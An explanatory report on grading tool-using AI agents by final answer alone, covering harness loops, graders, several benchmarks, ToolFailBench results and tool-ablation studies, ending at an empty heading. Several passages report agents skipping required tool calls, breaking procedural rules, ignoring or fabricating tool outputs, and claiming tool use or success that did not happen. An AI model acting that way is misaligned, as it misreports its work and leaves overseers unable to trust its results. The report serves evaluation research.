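# Grading tool-using AI agents by their final answer alone, and what it hides about their tool calls

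## What does a final-answer grader see of an agent's run?

In final-answer grading, a program compares an AI model's last answer with a reference answer and ignores everything the model did before it. The method dates from a time when models received a question and wrote one reply, so there was little else to grade. Models now often work as agents that search the web, run code or query databases, sometimes for dozens of steps, before answering. Many benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare models) still grade only the answer. Readers can therefore tell from a mark of "correct" that the agent gave the right answer, but not whether its searches or code contributed to it.

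### How an agent arrives at an answer

A language model only produces text and can't carry out a search or run a program by itself. Additional software, called the harness, sends the benchmark's questions to the model, executes its tool calls and passes its answer to the grader. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* has separate names for the part that turns a model into an agent and the part that hands out tasks and grades them, but this report calls both the harness.

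Inspect, a harness from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is a convenient example because its documentation spells out the mechanics. The loop goes roughly like this:

1. The harness sends the model the question, along with a description of each available tool and the arguments it takes.
2. The model writes a message. The message may contain a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments.
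3. The harness runs the tool and adds the tool result (whatever the tool returned) to the conversation.
4. The model reads the conversation so far and writes its next message. The loop continues until the model writes an answer instead of another call.

As UK AISI's *Custom Tools* explains, the model only generates a request for a tool call, and Inspect calls the function and returns the result. *AI Agent Systems*, Xu's (2026) survey of agent designs, adds a step in which the system validates a proposed action before executing it. In both cases, the model learns what a tool did only from what the harness sends back, which will matter when tools break.

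The full record of a run, with the model's messages, tool calls, tool results and final answer in order, is its trace. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, write it as

$$\mathcal{H}_T = \{q, (\tau_0, a_0, o_0), \ldots, (\tau_T, a_T)\}$$

where $q$ is the question, $\tau_t$ the model's reasoning at step $t$, $a_t$ its action and $o_t$ the observation that comes back. The last step has no observation, because the last action $a_T$ is the answer. Some researchers use the word more narrowly. For Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents*, a trace is just the list of tools with their inputs and outputs, and the answer stands apart from it.

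For example, a model with a tool that runs Python might be asked "How many primes are there below 30?", whose reference answer is 10. In a clean run, the model sends the tool one line of code, `sum(all(n % d for d in range(2, n)) for n in range(2, 30))`, which counts the numbers from 2 to 29 that have no smaller divisor apart from 1. The harness runs the line and returns "10". The model reads this and writes that there are ten primes below 30, with the number in the LaTeX box that mathematics benchmarks usually ask for, `\boxed{10}`. In the notation above, $a_0$ is the code, $o_0$ is the tool's "10", and $a_1$ is the model's "10", which comes from $o_0$.

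### From the last message to a verdict

The grader has to turn the model's last message into "correct" or "incorrect", usually in three steps.

The grader first extracts the answer. The prompt asks the model for a fixed format, such as a boxed expression or a line that begins with "Answer:", and the grader looks for that pattern. In NVIDIA's *Math (natural language)*, a guide to running mathematics benchmarks, the grader takes the last box in the solution by default. The grader then normalises the answer, removing differences that should not count. In UK AISI's *Standard Scorers*, the basic text matcher ignores case and white space, and its numeric setting also strips currency symbols and thousands separators, so "$1,000" matches "1000".

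The grader can compare the two answers in several ways. Exact match requires the normalised strings to be identical. Symbolic comparison is for mathematics, where equal answers can be written differently. Inspect's mathematical scorer, for example, parses fractions, roots, sets, matrices and algebraic expressions and tests them for equivalence. When neither method works, an LLM judge, which is a language model, receives the reference answer and decides whether the response matches it. The primes question is easy to grade because the grader only has to extract "10" from the box, compare it with the reference answer "10" and record a correct run.

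Final-answer grading can go wrong on harder material, often because the grader fails to extract the answer. Zhou (2026) ran different scoring rules on the same responses and found that one rule, which searched the last 300 characters for "Answer:", missed roughly 60 to 98 percent of the responses from the base versions of Qwen3, a family of open models, because the models had put their answers in boxes. Comparing the answer with the reference can also fail. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42 percent on CORE-Bench, where the grader rejected "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…" and some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. The score rose to 95 percent after these faults were fixed and the model was moved to a less restrictive harness.

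Extracting and comparing answers perfectly would remove these large errors, but the grader would still have no information about the tool calls.

### Same answer, same verdict

Write $a$ for the extracted answer, $r$ for the reference answer and $g$ for the comparison. The verdict on a run with trace $\mathcal{H}$ is then

$$V(\mathcal{H}) = g(q, a, r) \in \{0, 1\}.$$

The grade depends on the trace only through the final answer $a$. So if two runs $\mathcal{H}$ and $\mathcal{H}'$ on the same question end in the same answer, then $V(\mathcal{H}) = V(\mathcal{H}')$, whatever happened earlier. If the Python tool crashes on the primes question and the model writes "10" anyway, the run gets the same mark as the clean one. Likewise, an agent that researches carefully but miscopies the last digit scores zero, the same score as an agent that guessed wrong.

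A benchmark score is normally the average of $V$ over the questions, so it also depends only on the final answers. Replacing every run with a different one that ends in the same answer would leave the score unchanged. More questions or attempts give a tighter estimate of how often the agent is right, but they don't show how often it is right because of its tools.

An LLM judge may see more than the final answer. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives its judge the model's whole response, including the explanation before the answer, and a persuasive explanation could in principle sway the judge. The instructions try to prevent this by telling the judge to copy out the final answer first, not to try to solve the problem, and to "focus only on whether the answers match". Scale AI's leaderboard page for the benchmark, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, acknowledges that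 two judges may also disagree about borderline cases such as acceptable precision. An LLM judge's grade is therefore only an approximate measure of whether the final answer matches the correct one. But the judge still doesn't inspect the run, because its prompt has fields only for the question, the response and the correct answer, with no separate field for tool results.

### What happens when a tool fails

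The grader does not look at tool failures, so their effect on a score depends on the harness. Inspect separates expected errors from unexpected ones. By default, it reports an error to the model as the result of the call if a command times out, the agent lacks permission to read a file, or the output is too large or is binary data where text should be. Tool developers can also raise this kind of error deliberately. UK AISI reasons that the model may be able to recover by trying another command or reading another file. The run continues, and if it ends in the right answer, the grader marks it correct.

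If an unexpected error occurs, such as a lost connection to the container in which the agent's code runs, the harness stops the run and records the error rather than passing it to the model.

Some evaluations count a crashed run as a wrong answer, but in Inspect someone has to switch that option on. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* says that, by default, the first crashed run aborts the whole evaluation. If the researcher has chosen to tolerate some crashes, the evaluation continues, and the crashed runs get no score and are left out of the denominator. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four runs, of which one is correct, one is incorrect, one ends in an error, and one has a judge whose verdict the software cannot read. The reported accuracy is 1/2, because only the first two count. If the option for scoring crashed runs were on, and the run that ended in an error had left nothing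 correct behind, that run would count as a wrong answer and accuracy would fall to 1/3.

However, if a model makes a formatting mistake and its message lacks the required answer pattern, the run counts as incorrect and stays in the denominator.

So a network fault can reach the model as an error message in a run that still earns full marks, remove the run from the average, or lower the average. UK AISI warns that if some kinds of question trigger crashes more often, automatic retries give the agent extra attempts at those questions. All of this happens only if the tool raises an error. A search tool that returns an empty page with the status "ok" raises no error, and the harness passes the empty page to the model like any other result.

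### Five benchmarks and their graders

Humanity's Last Exam, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, with a strong emphasis on mathematics. Academic experts wrote them to be very hard and to have short, definite answers. About a quarter are multiple choice and the rest ask for an exact answer. The model writes an explanation, an answer and a confidence level, and the LLM judge described above marks the response. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, follows much the same procedure. It takes one answer per question and has a language model check whether it matches the reference answer. Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with 15.4 percent of the reference answers in the public set.

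The exam was designed for models without tools. Under its review guidelines, questions that need a calculator or running code count as artificially difficult because the models under test "cannot access these tools". The organisers also looked for questions that a model got right with web search and wrong without it, checked these by hand, and removed those that were easy to find online. Developers now run the exam with tools anyway. Wang and colleagues cite Grok 4, which scored 25.4 percent without web access and 38.6 percent with it. The 13-point gap is decent evidence that web access helped overall, but neither the gap nor the verdicts from the second run show which questions it helped with.

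*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), by contrast, tests assistants with tools on 466 questions that are conceptually simple for people but tedious to answer. One asks for the enrolment figure of a particular clinical trial on acne patients, as listed on a US government website; the answer is 90. Others come with a spreadsheet, an image or a recording. The model ends its reply with "FINAL ANSWER:" and a number, a few words or a short list. The grader then checks for a "quasi exact match", meaning an exact match after some normalisation suited to the type of answer. In 2023, human respondents scored 92 percent and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15 percent. A June 2026 entry on the GAIA leaderboard scored 93.36 percent.

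Mialon and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant may have either memorised a piece of evidence or found it by searching, and that they do not measure tool use in detail. They argue that memorising whole answers is unlikely to get a system far, partly because the answers do not appear in plain text in training data and partly because one can check the reasoning trace. The second safeguard has become weak in practice, because a submission to the GAIA leaderboard must contain a task identifier and an answer for each question, but the trace is optional.

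BrowseComp tests whether an agent can find obscure facts on the open web. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), people wrote its 1,266 questions, which were meant to be hard to solve but have short answers that are easy to verify. BrowseComp's creators also confirmed that the models of the time failed on them, including ChatGPT with browsing and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent. Researchers commonly grade the answers with a language model. *BrowseMaster* (2025), which presents a browsing agent, used the verifier model xVerify-9B for BrowseComp and OpenAI's GPT-4o for GAIA, even though GAIA has an exact-match scorer. Two scores on the same benchmark can therefore come from different graders.

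The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. This makes it one of the easiest benchmarks to grade, since the grader only has to read the integer in the last box and compare it with the correct answer. In the version "with Python", the harness also provides a code interpreter. This may change how the model solves a problem, since it can write a short program to try every case instead of reasoning about them. The grader can stay the same because it still compares two integers.

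Tau-bench, by contrast, grades an agent mainly on the state of a company's database at the end of a conversation. A second language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline, and the agent has to handle the request using the company's systems. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, where the test is whether the reservation exists in the database. An agent cannot pass such a check by falsely claiming success, which makes the check more reliable than reading the agent's last message.

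A database check still examines only the end of the run. If the final state $s$ replaces $a$ in the equation above, two runs that leave identical databases get identical verdicts from the check. Steps that only read information may leave the database unchanged. In an illustrative refund task, Anthropic pairs the check on the refund's status with a separate requirement that the agent call a tool to verify the customer's identity. The refund's status alone would not show whether the agent had made that call.

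### Why the method is popular

Cost is the obvious reason to grade only the final answer. Comparing two strings costs almost nothing, and an LLM judge needs one short request per answer, whereas a person reading a long trace needs time and often expertise. Final-answer grading is also easy to repeat. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* describes how researchers can store finished runs and score them later, without paying to generate the answers again. With a code-based grader, anyone who has the stored answers should get the same score. An LLM judge's scores may vary slightly, so Scale AI asks people to document which judge and prompt they used.

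The better argument for final-answer grading is that it is fair to different methods. Most problems have several good solutions, and a benchmark's writer will not have thought of all of them. Mialon and colleagues sorted their questions into difficulty levels by the steps and tools that human annotators used, but noted that an AI system might well proceed differently. Anthropic found that tests requiring particular tool calls in a particular order are too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not anticipate. It advises that it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". A later section considers how far that advice holds when the path is what one wants to measure. For the primes question, the advice is surely largely right, because a model that lists the ten primes from memory without using Python has made no mistake, and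 a grader that required a tool call would mark it down anyway.

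## In what ways can a correct answer hide a bad tool call?

When a model lists ten primes from memory, its correct answer is no evidence about the Python tool. The same is true in some more serious cases, where the tool crashes, returns a wrong value, or produces the right value by luck, and the model still answers correctly.

### Four questions about a tool call

Four questions separate these cases:

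- Did the model call a tool? It did if the harness executed a request. Text that only looks like a call does not count.
- Did the call work? It did if the request was a sound way to get the information and the tool carried it out. A call can fail with an error message, an empty reply or a wrong value. It also fails if the code is wrong and happens to print the right number.
- Did the model use the result? It did if the answer rests on what the tool returned, whether the model copied the value or reasoned from it.
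- Did the model need the result? It did if it would have answered incorrectly without it.

The trace contains at least some evidence on whether the model made a call, whether the call worked and whether the answer is based on the result. It can't directly show whether the model needed the call, because that depends on how the model would have answered without the result. Need is also a matter of degree, since a model may answer a question correctly without tools on some attempts and not on others. The next section covers how researchers test for it.

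Some combinations are impossible. A model that made no call has no result to use, and a model that answered correctly without using a result did not need it in that run. This leaves seven combinations that can end in a correct answer:

| Called? | Worked? | Used? | Needed? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes | The tool supplied what the model lacked |
| yes | yes | yes | no | Redundant call |
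| yes | yes | no | no | Redundant call whose result the model ignored |
| yes | no | yes | yes | Accidental success |
| yes | no | yes | no | Accidental success on a question the model could answer anyway |
| yes | no | no | no | Failed call, with the answer from elsewhere |
| no | – | – | no | Skipped call |

All seven rows of the table earn the same mark, so anyone who reads a benchmark score as a measure of tool use is assuming that the calls belong in the top row. Not all of the other six rows are bad. A redundant call only wastes some time and money, and skipping a call is fine if the task doesn't require one. Skipping would be a fault in Anthropic's refund example, where the agent has to verify the customer's identity even if it would have guessed right. The table describes single calls because a long run can contain dozens of them, and one run may include several kinds.

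### Four more runs of the primes question

In the clean run from the previous section, the model counted the primes below 30 with working code and copied the result. Here are four other runs that also end in `\boxed{10}`:

- In the crash run, the model sends `sum(isprime(n) for n in range(2, 30))` but forgets to import a function called `isprime`. Python returns an error, and the model writes 10 from memory.
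- In the override run, the model uses the original code but types `range(2, 29)`. Python's `range` stops one short of its upper limit, so the code checks the numbers from 2 to 28, misses 29 and returns 9. The model writes 10 anyway.
- In the no-call run, the model lists the primes from memory and counts them.
- In the two-bug run, the model sends `sum(all(n % d for d in range(2, n)) for n in range(1, 29))`. This code starts at 1, which it counts as prime because there are no divisors to try, and it stops before 29. It has gained one number and lost another, so it returns 10, and the model copies the result.

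In the override run, the final answer doesn't show whether the model used the tool's result. The model may have noticed that its code had stopped at 28 and added 29 to the count, which would be a good use of the 9 that the code returned. Or it may have ignored the 9 because it preferred its memory.

All four kinds of run have parallels in published experiments. Crashed code, for example, often comes before a correct answer. In *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, Bai, Min and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to write and run Python while solving mathematics problems. They tested it on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, with 16 attempts at each. Of its 345 correct responses, 39.4 percent contained code that failed to run, and in 34.5 percent the last piece of code failed. Only about 5 percent of the correct responses, then, had a crash and ended on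 code that ran. In the other responses with crashes, the model must have relied on earlier code or its own reasoning. Bai and colleagues suggest that error messages can help by prompting the model to rethink, which may be true of some responses. The model is small and dates from 2025, so current models may write code that crashes less often.

Runs in which the model overrides an incorrect tool result seem to be rarer, at least among small models. In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) asked models 542 factual questions without tools, then asked again with a tool result they had made either correct or incorrect. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters kept a correct answer despite an incorrect tool result in only 6.5 to 17.1 percent of cases, and a model with 70 billion parameters did so in 21 percent. These figures are rough, since rewording the instructions moved the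 small models' rates by 7 to 15 points, and looking up facts is different from doing arithmetic. Two annotators also read 120 responses that followed an incorrect tool result and found none that mentioned the disagreement, so someone reading a trace can't count on the model to point out a conflict.

*Willful Disobedience* (2026) documents skipped tool calls that a grader can miss. It examines runs on the τ² benchmark, which checks the final database, as tau-bench does, and the agent's final communication. Agents were supposed to do sums with a calculator tool, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet skipped it 11 times and did the arithmetic in its message, for example writing that $248 + $259 = $507. The sum is correct, so the run could still earn full marks. Of 58 runs with a perfect score, 48 broke at least one procedural rule, though many violations were minor, such as sending text and a tool call in the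 same message.

The closest parallel to the two-bug run involves no tools. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had physicists and language models check 237 step-by-step solutions to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 contained a false step. One question asked how many eigenvalues in a set lie below 14. The model wrongly concluded that two of them were equal, when they are about 11.79 and 11.85, but its count was still right because both lie below 14.

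Yeadon and colleagues judged that only 2 of the 24 solutions lacked a valid argument for the answer. Another 7 contained a wrong number or faulty algebra that did not affect what the question asked for, which also resembles the two-bug run. These 9 solutions make up about 6 percent of the correct answers. The remaining 15 had errors in side remarks, or in passages that the model repaired or was only exploring. These counts are uncertain, because the human and AI reviewers agreed only 79 percent of the time on whether a solution contained an error.

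### Why a fault can stay invisible

Software testers have known this problem for decades, because programs with bugs often pass their tests. They call it coincidental correctness, which Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues (2018), in *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark*, define as a defective program producing the correct output even though the defective part ran. Voas and Miller, in *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, give three conditions that must all hold before a bug causes a wrong output:

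1. The input makes the program execute the faulty code.
2. The faulty code produces a wrong intermediate value.
3. The wrong value carries through to the output.

Voas (1992), in *PIE*, proposed estimating a probability for each condition. If $E$ stands for executing the fault, $I$ for producing a wrong intermediate value and $C$ for carrying it through to the output, the chance that a test exposes the fault is

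$$P(\text{wrong output}) = P(E) \cdot P(I \mid E) \cdot P(C \mid I).$$

If any of the three factors is small, the fault will usually stay invisible.

In the two-bug run, the faulty code always executes, so the first condition holds. The second also holds, because the code counts 1 as a prime and its running count is one too high through 28. The third fails at the last step, where correct code would count 29 and reach 10, but the faulty code has already stopped at 10. Voas and Miller call such an error "cancelled".

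In a count of the primes below $N$, the two bugs cancel only if $N - 1$ is prime. If the question asked for primes below 40, the code would return 13 instead of 12, because it would still count 1, but skipping 39 would not remove a prime. Abou Assi and colleagues warn that coincidental correctness makes programs look more reliable than they are, since an unrelated change to the code can expose a hidden defect. Similarly, a different question can expose the bugs in the agent's code, but a benchmark containing only the first question would miss them.

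A fault can also run without producing a wrong value. Abou Assi and colleagues call this weak coincidental correctness and illustrate it with a function that should find the median of $x$, $y$ and $z$ but in one branch picks $y$ instead of $x$. If the inputs are 3, 3 and 5, $x$ and $y$ are equal, so the function still returns the correct median.

Errors cancel out more easily on some questions than on others. Voas and Miller compare the number of possible inputs to a piece of code with the number of possible outputs, and expect faults to go unnoticed more easily when the ratio is high. Counting has a very high ratio, with about 537 million possible sets of numbers from 1 to 29 but only 30 possible counts. More than 20 million of these sets have exactly ten members, and only one of them is the set of primes. If the question had asked for the sum of the primes, the faulty code would have returned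 101 instead of 129. Benchmark questions tend to have short answers, such as a count or a multiple-choice letter, which probably conceal the most errors.

Estimates of how often this happens in ordinary software depend on what researchers measure. In a study of 395 real bugs in Java programs, Abou Assi and colleagues found 38.1 times as many tests that passed despite a wrong intermediate value as tests that failed. Du, Palepu and Jones (2024), in *Ripples of a Mutation*, inserted more than 40,000 artificial bugs into ten projects and found that 84.9 to 92.6 percent of wrong values survived to the end of the test. These results are compatible because Du and colleagues count a wrong value as surviving if it is anywhere in the data the test could have inspected. Many of these tests still passed because they inspected something else. In one example, a bug switches off a customer's membership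 just after the monthly payment, and the test passes because it checks the customer's balance but not the membership.

Du and colleagues therefore use a fourth condition, that the test must examine the part that is wrong. This condition also applies to AI agents, although there is no reason to expect the percentages to carry over. In the crash and override runs, the error message and the wrong 9 remain in the trace, but the grader doesn't read them. Someone who read the tool results would catch both. That reader would miss the problem in the two-bug run, because its tool result is correct and only reading the code would expose the bugs. The no-call run has no faulty step, so a checker would have to know that the task required a call.

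### ToolFailBench

The four faulty runs are hard to tell apart because they all end with the answer 10. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) has 1,000 tasks designed so that using a tool and skipping it should lead to different answers. The tasks are split evenly between finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate.

In 750 of the tasks, the model needs a tool, and a simulated tool returns a value chosen to contradict what the model probably remembers. For example, the tool might return a share price of $247.83 when a model relying on its training data would answer about $180. A model that answers $247.83 almost certainly got the figure from the tool. The other 250 tasks are controls that test general knowledge, such as definitions, and the model should answer them directly even though tools are available.

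Each run has two steps. The model first decides whether to call a tool, and the harness returns the prepared value if it does. The model then writes its answer and can make no further calls. A rule-based program and two LLM judges vote on a label for the run. There are four labels for bad tool use:

- Tool-Skip means that the task required a tool and the model made no valid call. This includes refusals and calls that the model wrote as ordinary text.
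- Result-Ignore means that the model called the tool but its answer does not reflect the returned value.
- Output-Fabrication means that the model called the tool and then added invented details, such as figures or dates, that the tool had not returned.
- Unnecessary-Tool-Use means that the model called a tool on a control task.

These labels cover whether the model called a tool, used the result and needed it, but not whether the call worked, because the simulated tools always return their prepared values. Models can also invent values after a failed call, which is the subject of *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) and of a later section.

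Soni reports results for 19 models. The clean-use rate is the share of the 750 tool tasks on which the model called the tool and used its value without inventing anything. Control accuracy is the share of control tasks that the model answered correctly without a call. These are six of the models, with all figures in percent:

| Model | Clean use | Tool-Skip | Result-Ignore | Output-Fabrication | Unnecessary-Tool-Use | Control accuracy |
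|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.33 | 11.80 | 1.74 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 97.18 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.33 | 19.87 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 98.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.28 | 15.64 | 4.41 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 100.00 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.00 | 18.57 | 2.02 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 98.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.58 | 24.23 | 11.17 | 2.02 | 77.73 | 8.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.32 | 20.64 | 30.43 | 1.61 | 98.39 | 0.00 |

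Grok-4.3 had the best clean-use rate, at 86.33 percent, though its lead over the next model was within the margin of error. For most models, skipped calls were by far the most common failure. Models with similar clean-use rates can also fail in different ways. Qwen3.6-27B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have nearly equal rates, but Claude skipped fewer calls and ignored more results.

The sharpest contrast is between Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which are about the same size. Llama called a tool on 77.73 percent of the control tasks and had a control accuracy of 8.91 percent, while Qwen called no tools and had an accuracy of 98.00 percent. Since both Llama models behaved this way, Soni attributes the difference to the model family and its training rather than to size. Any control task with a tool call counts against the model even if the answer is right, so a final-answer grader might have marked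 many of Llama's failed runs correct.

Models also ignored tool results more often in some fields than in others. Excluding the two Llama models, the median rate measured by the rule-based program was 12.24 percent in finance and 0.68 percent in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that models may use share prices and similar figures they remember instead of the tool's values.

The text of an answer can also mislead readers about tool use. GLM-4-9B, which is not among the 19, never made a valid call on the tool tasks, yet some of its answers cited a tool by name and gave plausible values.

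The labels are reasonably reliable but not exact. Agreement between the three raters was 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The rule-based program alone put the average clean-use rate at 71 percent, compared with 75 percent for the vote, mainly because it could miss correct answers in unexpected wording. The tasks are also short, with one question and no chance to recover from an earlier mistake, so the rates may differ in longer runs.

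### When memory and tool agree

ToolFailBench can detect skipped calls because of how Soni chose the values. Suppose that the model remembers the answer $m$ and the tool would return $t$. A model that skips the call answers $m$, and one that uses the result answers $t$. With the grader $g$ from the previous section, skipping the call changes the mark only if

$$g(q, m, r) \neq g(q, t, r).$$

Soni sets the expected answer $r$ to the tool's value $t$, and picks a $t$ that probably differs from $m$, the model's answer from memory. A model that skips the call is then usually wrong. But for the primes question, $m$, $t$ and $r$ are all 10, so skipping the call doesn't change the score.

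Models can answer many public benchmark questions correctly without using tools. In *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025) had models answer questions from five well-known benchmarks, including AIME 2024, once from memory only and once with tools only. GPT-4o was right both ways on 74.2 percent of the questions, right only with tools on 7.2 percent and right only from memory on 2.7 percent. By these figures, it would score 81.4 percent if it always used tools and 76.9 percent if it never did, so skipping every call would lower its score by only 4.5 points.

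Three other large models were right both ways on 62 to 73 percent of the questions. The overlap was much smaller for some models, and only 21 percent for the reasoning model QwQ. The method is imperfect because a model told to use only tools may still draw on its memory. Newer models probably know more of the answers, which would make skipped calls even harder to detect on the same questions.

However, choosing tool values that contradict memory can reward a model for simply copying the tool. Soni tells the models in the prompt to treat the tool's value as the truth, even if it contradicts what they remember. A model that copies whatever the tool returns would therefore do very well on the 750 tool tasks, but it would also copy the 9 in the override run. Varlamov and colleagues avoid this problem by including questions where the model's memory is right and the tool is wrong, as well as the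 reverse, so a model can't do well by always trusting one or the other.

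## How can one tell whether a tool contributed to a correct answer?

A trace can't show whether a model needed a tool, so researchers use tool ablation. They rerun a task with the tools, or their results, removed or replaced, and check whether the answer changes. For the primes question, one could switch Python off and ask again. A model that still answers 10 did not need the tool, though it may have used it the first time.

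Ablations range from crude ones, which switch off every tool and compare scores with and without tools, to fine-grained ones, which change only a single tool result in the middle of a run.

### Comparing scores, then questions

If $A_{\text{with}}$ is a model's accuracy with tools and $A_{\text{without}}$ its accuracy without them, the gap is

$$G = A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}.$$

Grok 4's gain of 13 points from web access on Humanity's Last Exam is a gap of this kind.

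Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, compared the scores of two open agents, Thyme and DeepEyesV2, with and without tools. Both agents derive from a model with 7 billion parameters and answer questions about images by writing code that edits an image, reads text from it or does a calculation. Guo and colleagues ran each agent on 15 benchmarks covering photographs, text recognition, charts and mathematics, first as released and then with a prompt that forbade code. DeepEyesV2 scored higher with tools on six benchmarks and lower on nine. It scored 88.1 percent with tools and 83.3 percent without on ChartQA, but 37.8 percent with tools and 43.1 percent without on WeMath, a mathematics benchmark. Scores varied by up to 1.3 points between repeated runs, so some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance.

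A gap near zero is ambiguous. The tools may have changed few answers, or they may have corrected about as many as they spoiled. Telling these apart requires a comparison question by question. If $S_{\text{with}}$ and $S_{\text{without}}$ are the sets of questions that the model solves with and without tools, the overlap is

$$\frac{|S_{\text{with}} \cap S_{\text{without}}|}{|S_{\text{with}}|}.$$

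Guo and colleagues tested performance without tools in two ways. They ran the agent with code forbidden, and they trained a separate text-only model on data from DeepEyesV2's pool after removing the tool calls. The code-free agent, the text-only model, or both solved 93.2 percent of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, and 96.0 percent of those that Thyme solved.

Both figures combine two tool-free attempts, which have more chances of success than one. The benchmark-level counts imply that the agents with code forbidden solved about 85 percent (DeepEyesV2) and 91 percent (Thyme) by themselves. Thyme also called a tool in only 804 runs, compared with 28,144 for DeepEyesV2 on the same benchmarks. Its 96.0 percent therefore mostly describes questions on which it had skipped its tools anyway, so DeepEyesV2's figure is more informative. The share of DeepEyesV2's successes that neither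 tool-free setting solved was 25.7 percent on MathVision, a set of competition-style mathematics problems with pictures, but 0.7 percent on the text-recognition benchmark OCRBench.

The overlap leaves out questions that the agent got wrong with tools. A four-way table includes them. These are Guo and colleagues' figures for runs in which the agent called a tool, compared with the same agent with code forbidden, in percent:

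| Outcome | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with tools and without | 52.3 | 71.3 |
| Wrong with tools and without | 29.0 | 20.3 |
| Correct only with tools | 9.3 | 4.5 |
| Correct only without tools | 9.4 | 4.0 |

The gap on these runs is the third row minus the fourth, which is −0.1 points for DeepEyesV2 and +0.5 for Thyme. Yet DeepEyesV2's mark changed on 18.7 percent of the questions. Comparing the agents with the text-only model gave similar results. On a few benchmarks, the tools seemed to help more often than they hurt. On TreeBench, which tests detailed understanding of photographs, DeepEyesV2 was correct only with tools in 19.3 percent of cases and only without them in 10.9 percent.

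Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, split the last two rows again, by whether the model called the tool:

$$G = (\text{gain}_{\text{call}} + \text{gain}_{\text{no call}}) - (\text{harm}_{\text{call}} + \text{harm}_{\text{no call}}).$$

The terms without a call are included because offering a tool changes the prompt, which can change the answer even if the model never calls the tool. Even a gain after a call may have little to do with the tool's result. Ma and colleagues collected 269 such gains by two models that could crop and enlarge parts of an image, and asked two doctoral students and the model Gemini 3 Pro whether the tool use made sense. All three raters approved of the tool use in 174 of the 187 gains by Qwen3-VL, whose developers had trained it with this tool, but in only 52 of the 82 by the older Qwen2.5-VL.

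### Replacing the tool with a dummy

Switching a tool off removes several things at once: the result, the calling procedure and the special prompt that explains it. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, separated these by testing models under four conditions:

1. The model reasons in ordinary text and has no tools.
2. The model gets a prompt in the format used for tool calls, but still has no tools.
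3. The model goes through the whole tool-calling loop, but a dummy tool returns nothing useful.
4. The model goes through the same loop with working tools.

If $A_1$ to $A_4$ are the four accuracies, the gap is the sum of three steps:

$$A_4 - A_1 = \underbrace{(A_2 - A_1)}_{\text{formatting}} + \underbrace{(A_3 - A_2)}_{\text{protocol}} + \underbrace{(A_4 - A_3)}_{\text{execution}}.$$

Zhang and colleagues used two older benchmarks. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, for which the agent had a calculator. HotpotQA asks questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, and the agent had tools for searching and reading the text supplied with each question. Each question appeared once in its original wording and four times with distracting or repetitive sentences added, and the text was the same under all four conditions. Two of their six combinations of model and benchmark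 show how different the results can be:

| | GPT-4.1-mini on HotpotQA | Qwen3-4B on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning, no tools | 87.06 | 85.44 |
| Tool-call format, no tools | 85.66 | 84.84 |
| Dummy tool | 84.87 | 30.64 |
| Working tools | 86.44 | 52.08 |
| Formatting cost | −1.40 | −0.60 |
| Protocol cost | −0.79 | −54.20 |
| Execution gain | +1.57 | +21.44 |
| Total | −0.62 | −33.36 |

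For GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, all three steps are small. The working tools recovered most of the accuracy lost to the format and the protocol, leaving a loss of 0.62 points, or about 11 answers out of 1,785.

Replacing the dummy calculator with a working one raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, by 21.44 points, so the calculator's results clearly mattered. But the model was still 33.36 points less accurate with the working calculator than with no tools. Anyone who compared only those two conditions might wrongly conclude that the model ignored its calculator.

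The split between protocol cost and execution gain is somewhat doubtful, though, because the prompt told the agent with tools to use the calculator for all arithmetic and not to compute in its head. A model that obeys this instruction can't continue if the calculator returns nothing, so part of the 54 points probably reflects a broken calculator rather than the burden of calling one. If so, the execution gain is too large by the same amount, and the total is unaffected. The added instructions can't explain the total, because with the original wording Qwen3-4B scored 91.00 percent by ordinary reasoning and 51.20 percent with the calculator.

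Zhang and colleagues also used these conditions to check whether ordinary reasoning could solve the questions that a tool helped with. Qwen3-4B answered 673 questions correctly with the calculator but incorrectly with the dummy, and it also got 603 of those (89.6 percent) right by ordinary reasoning. For GPT-4.1-mini with search on HotpotQA, the figure was 32 out of 57 (56.1 percent). Search helped with few questions, but it was necessary for a larger share of them than the calculator was.

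### Keeping the call and deleting the result

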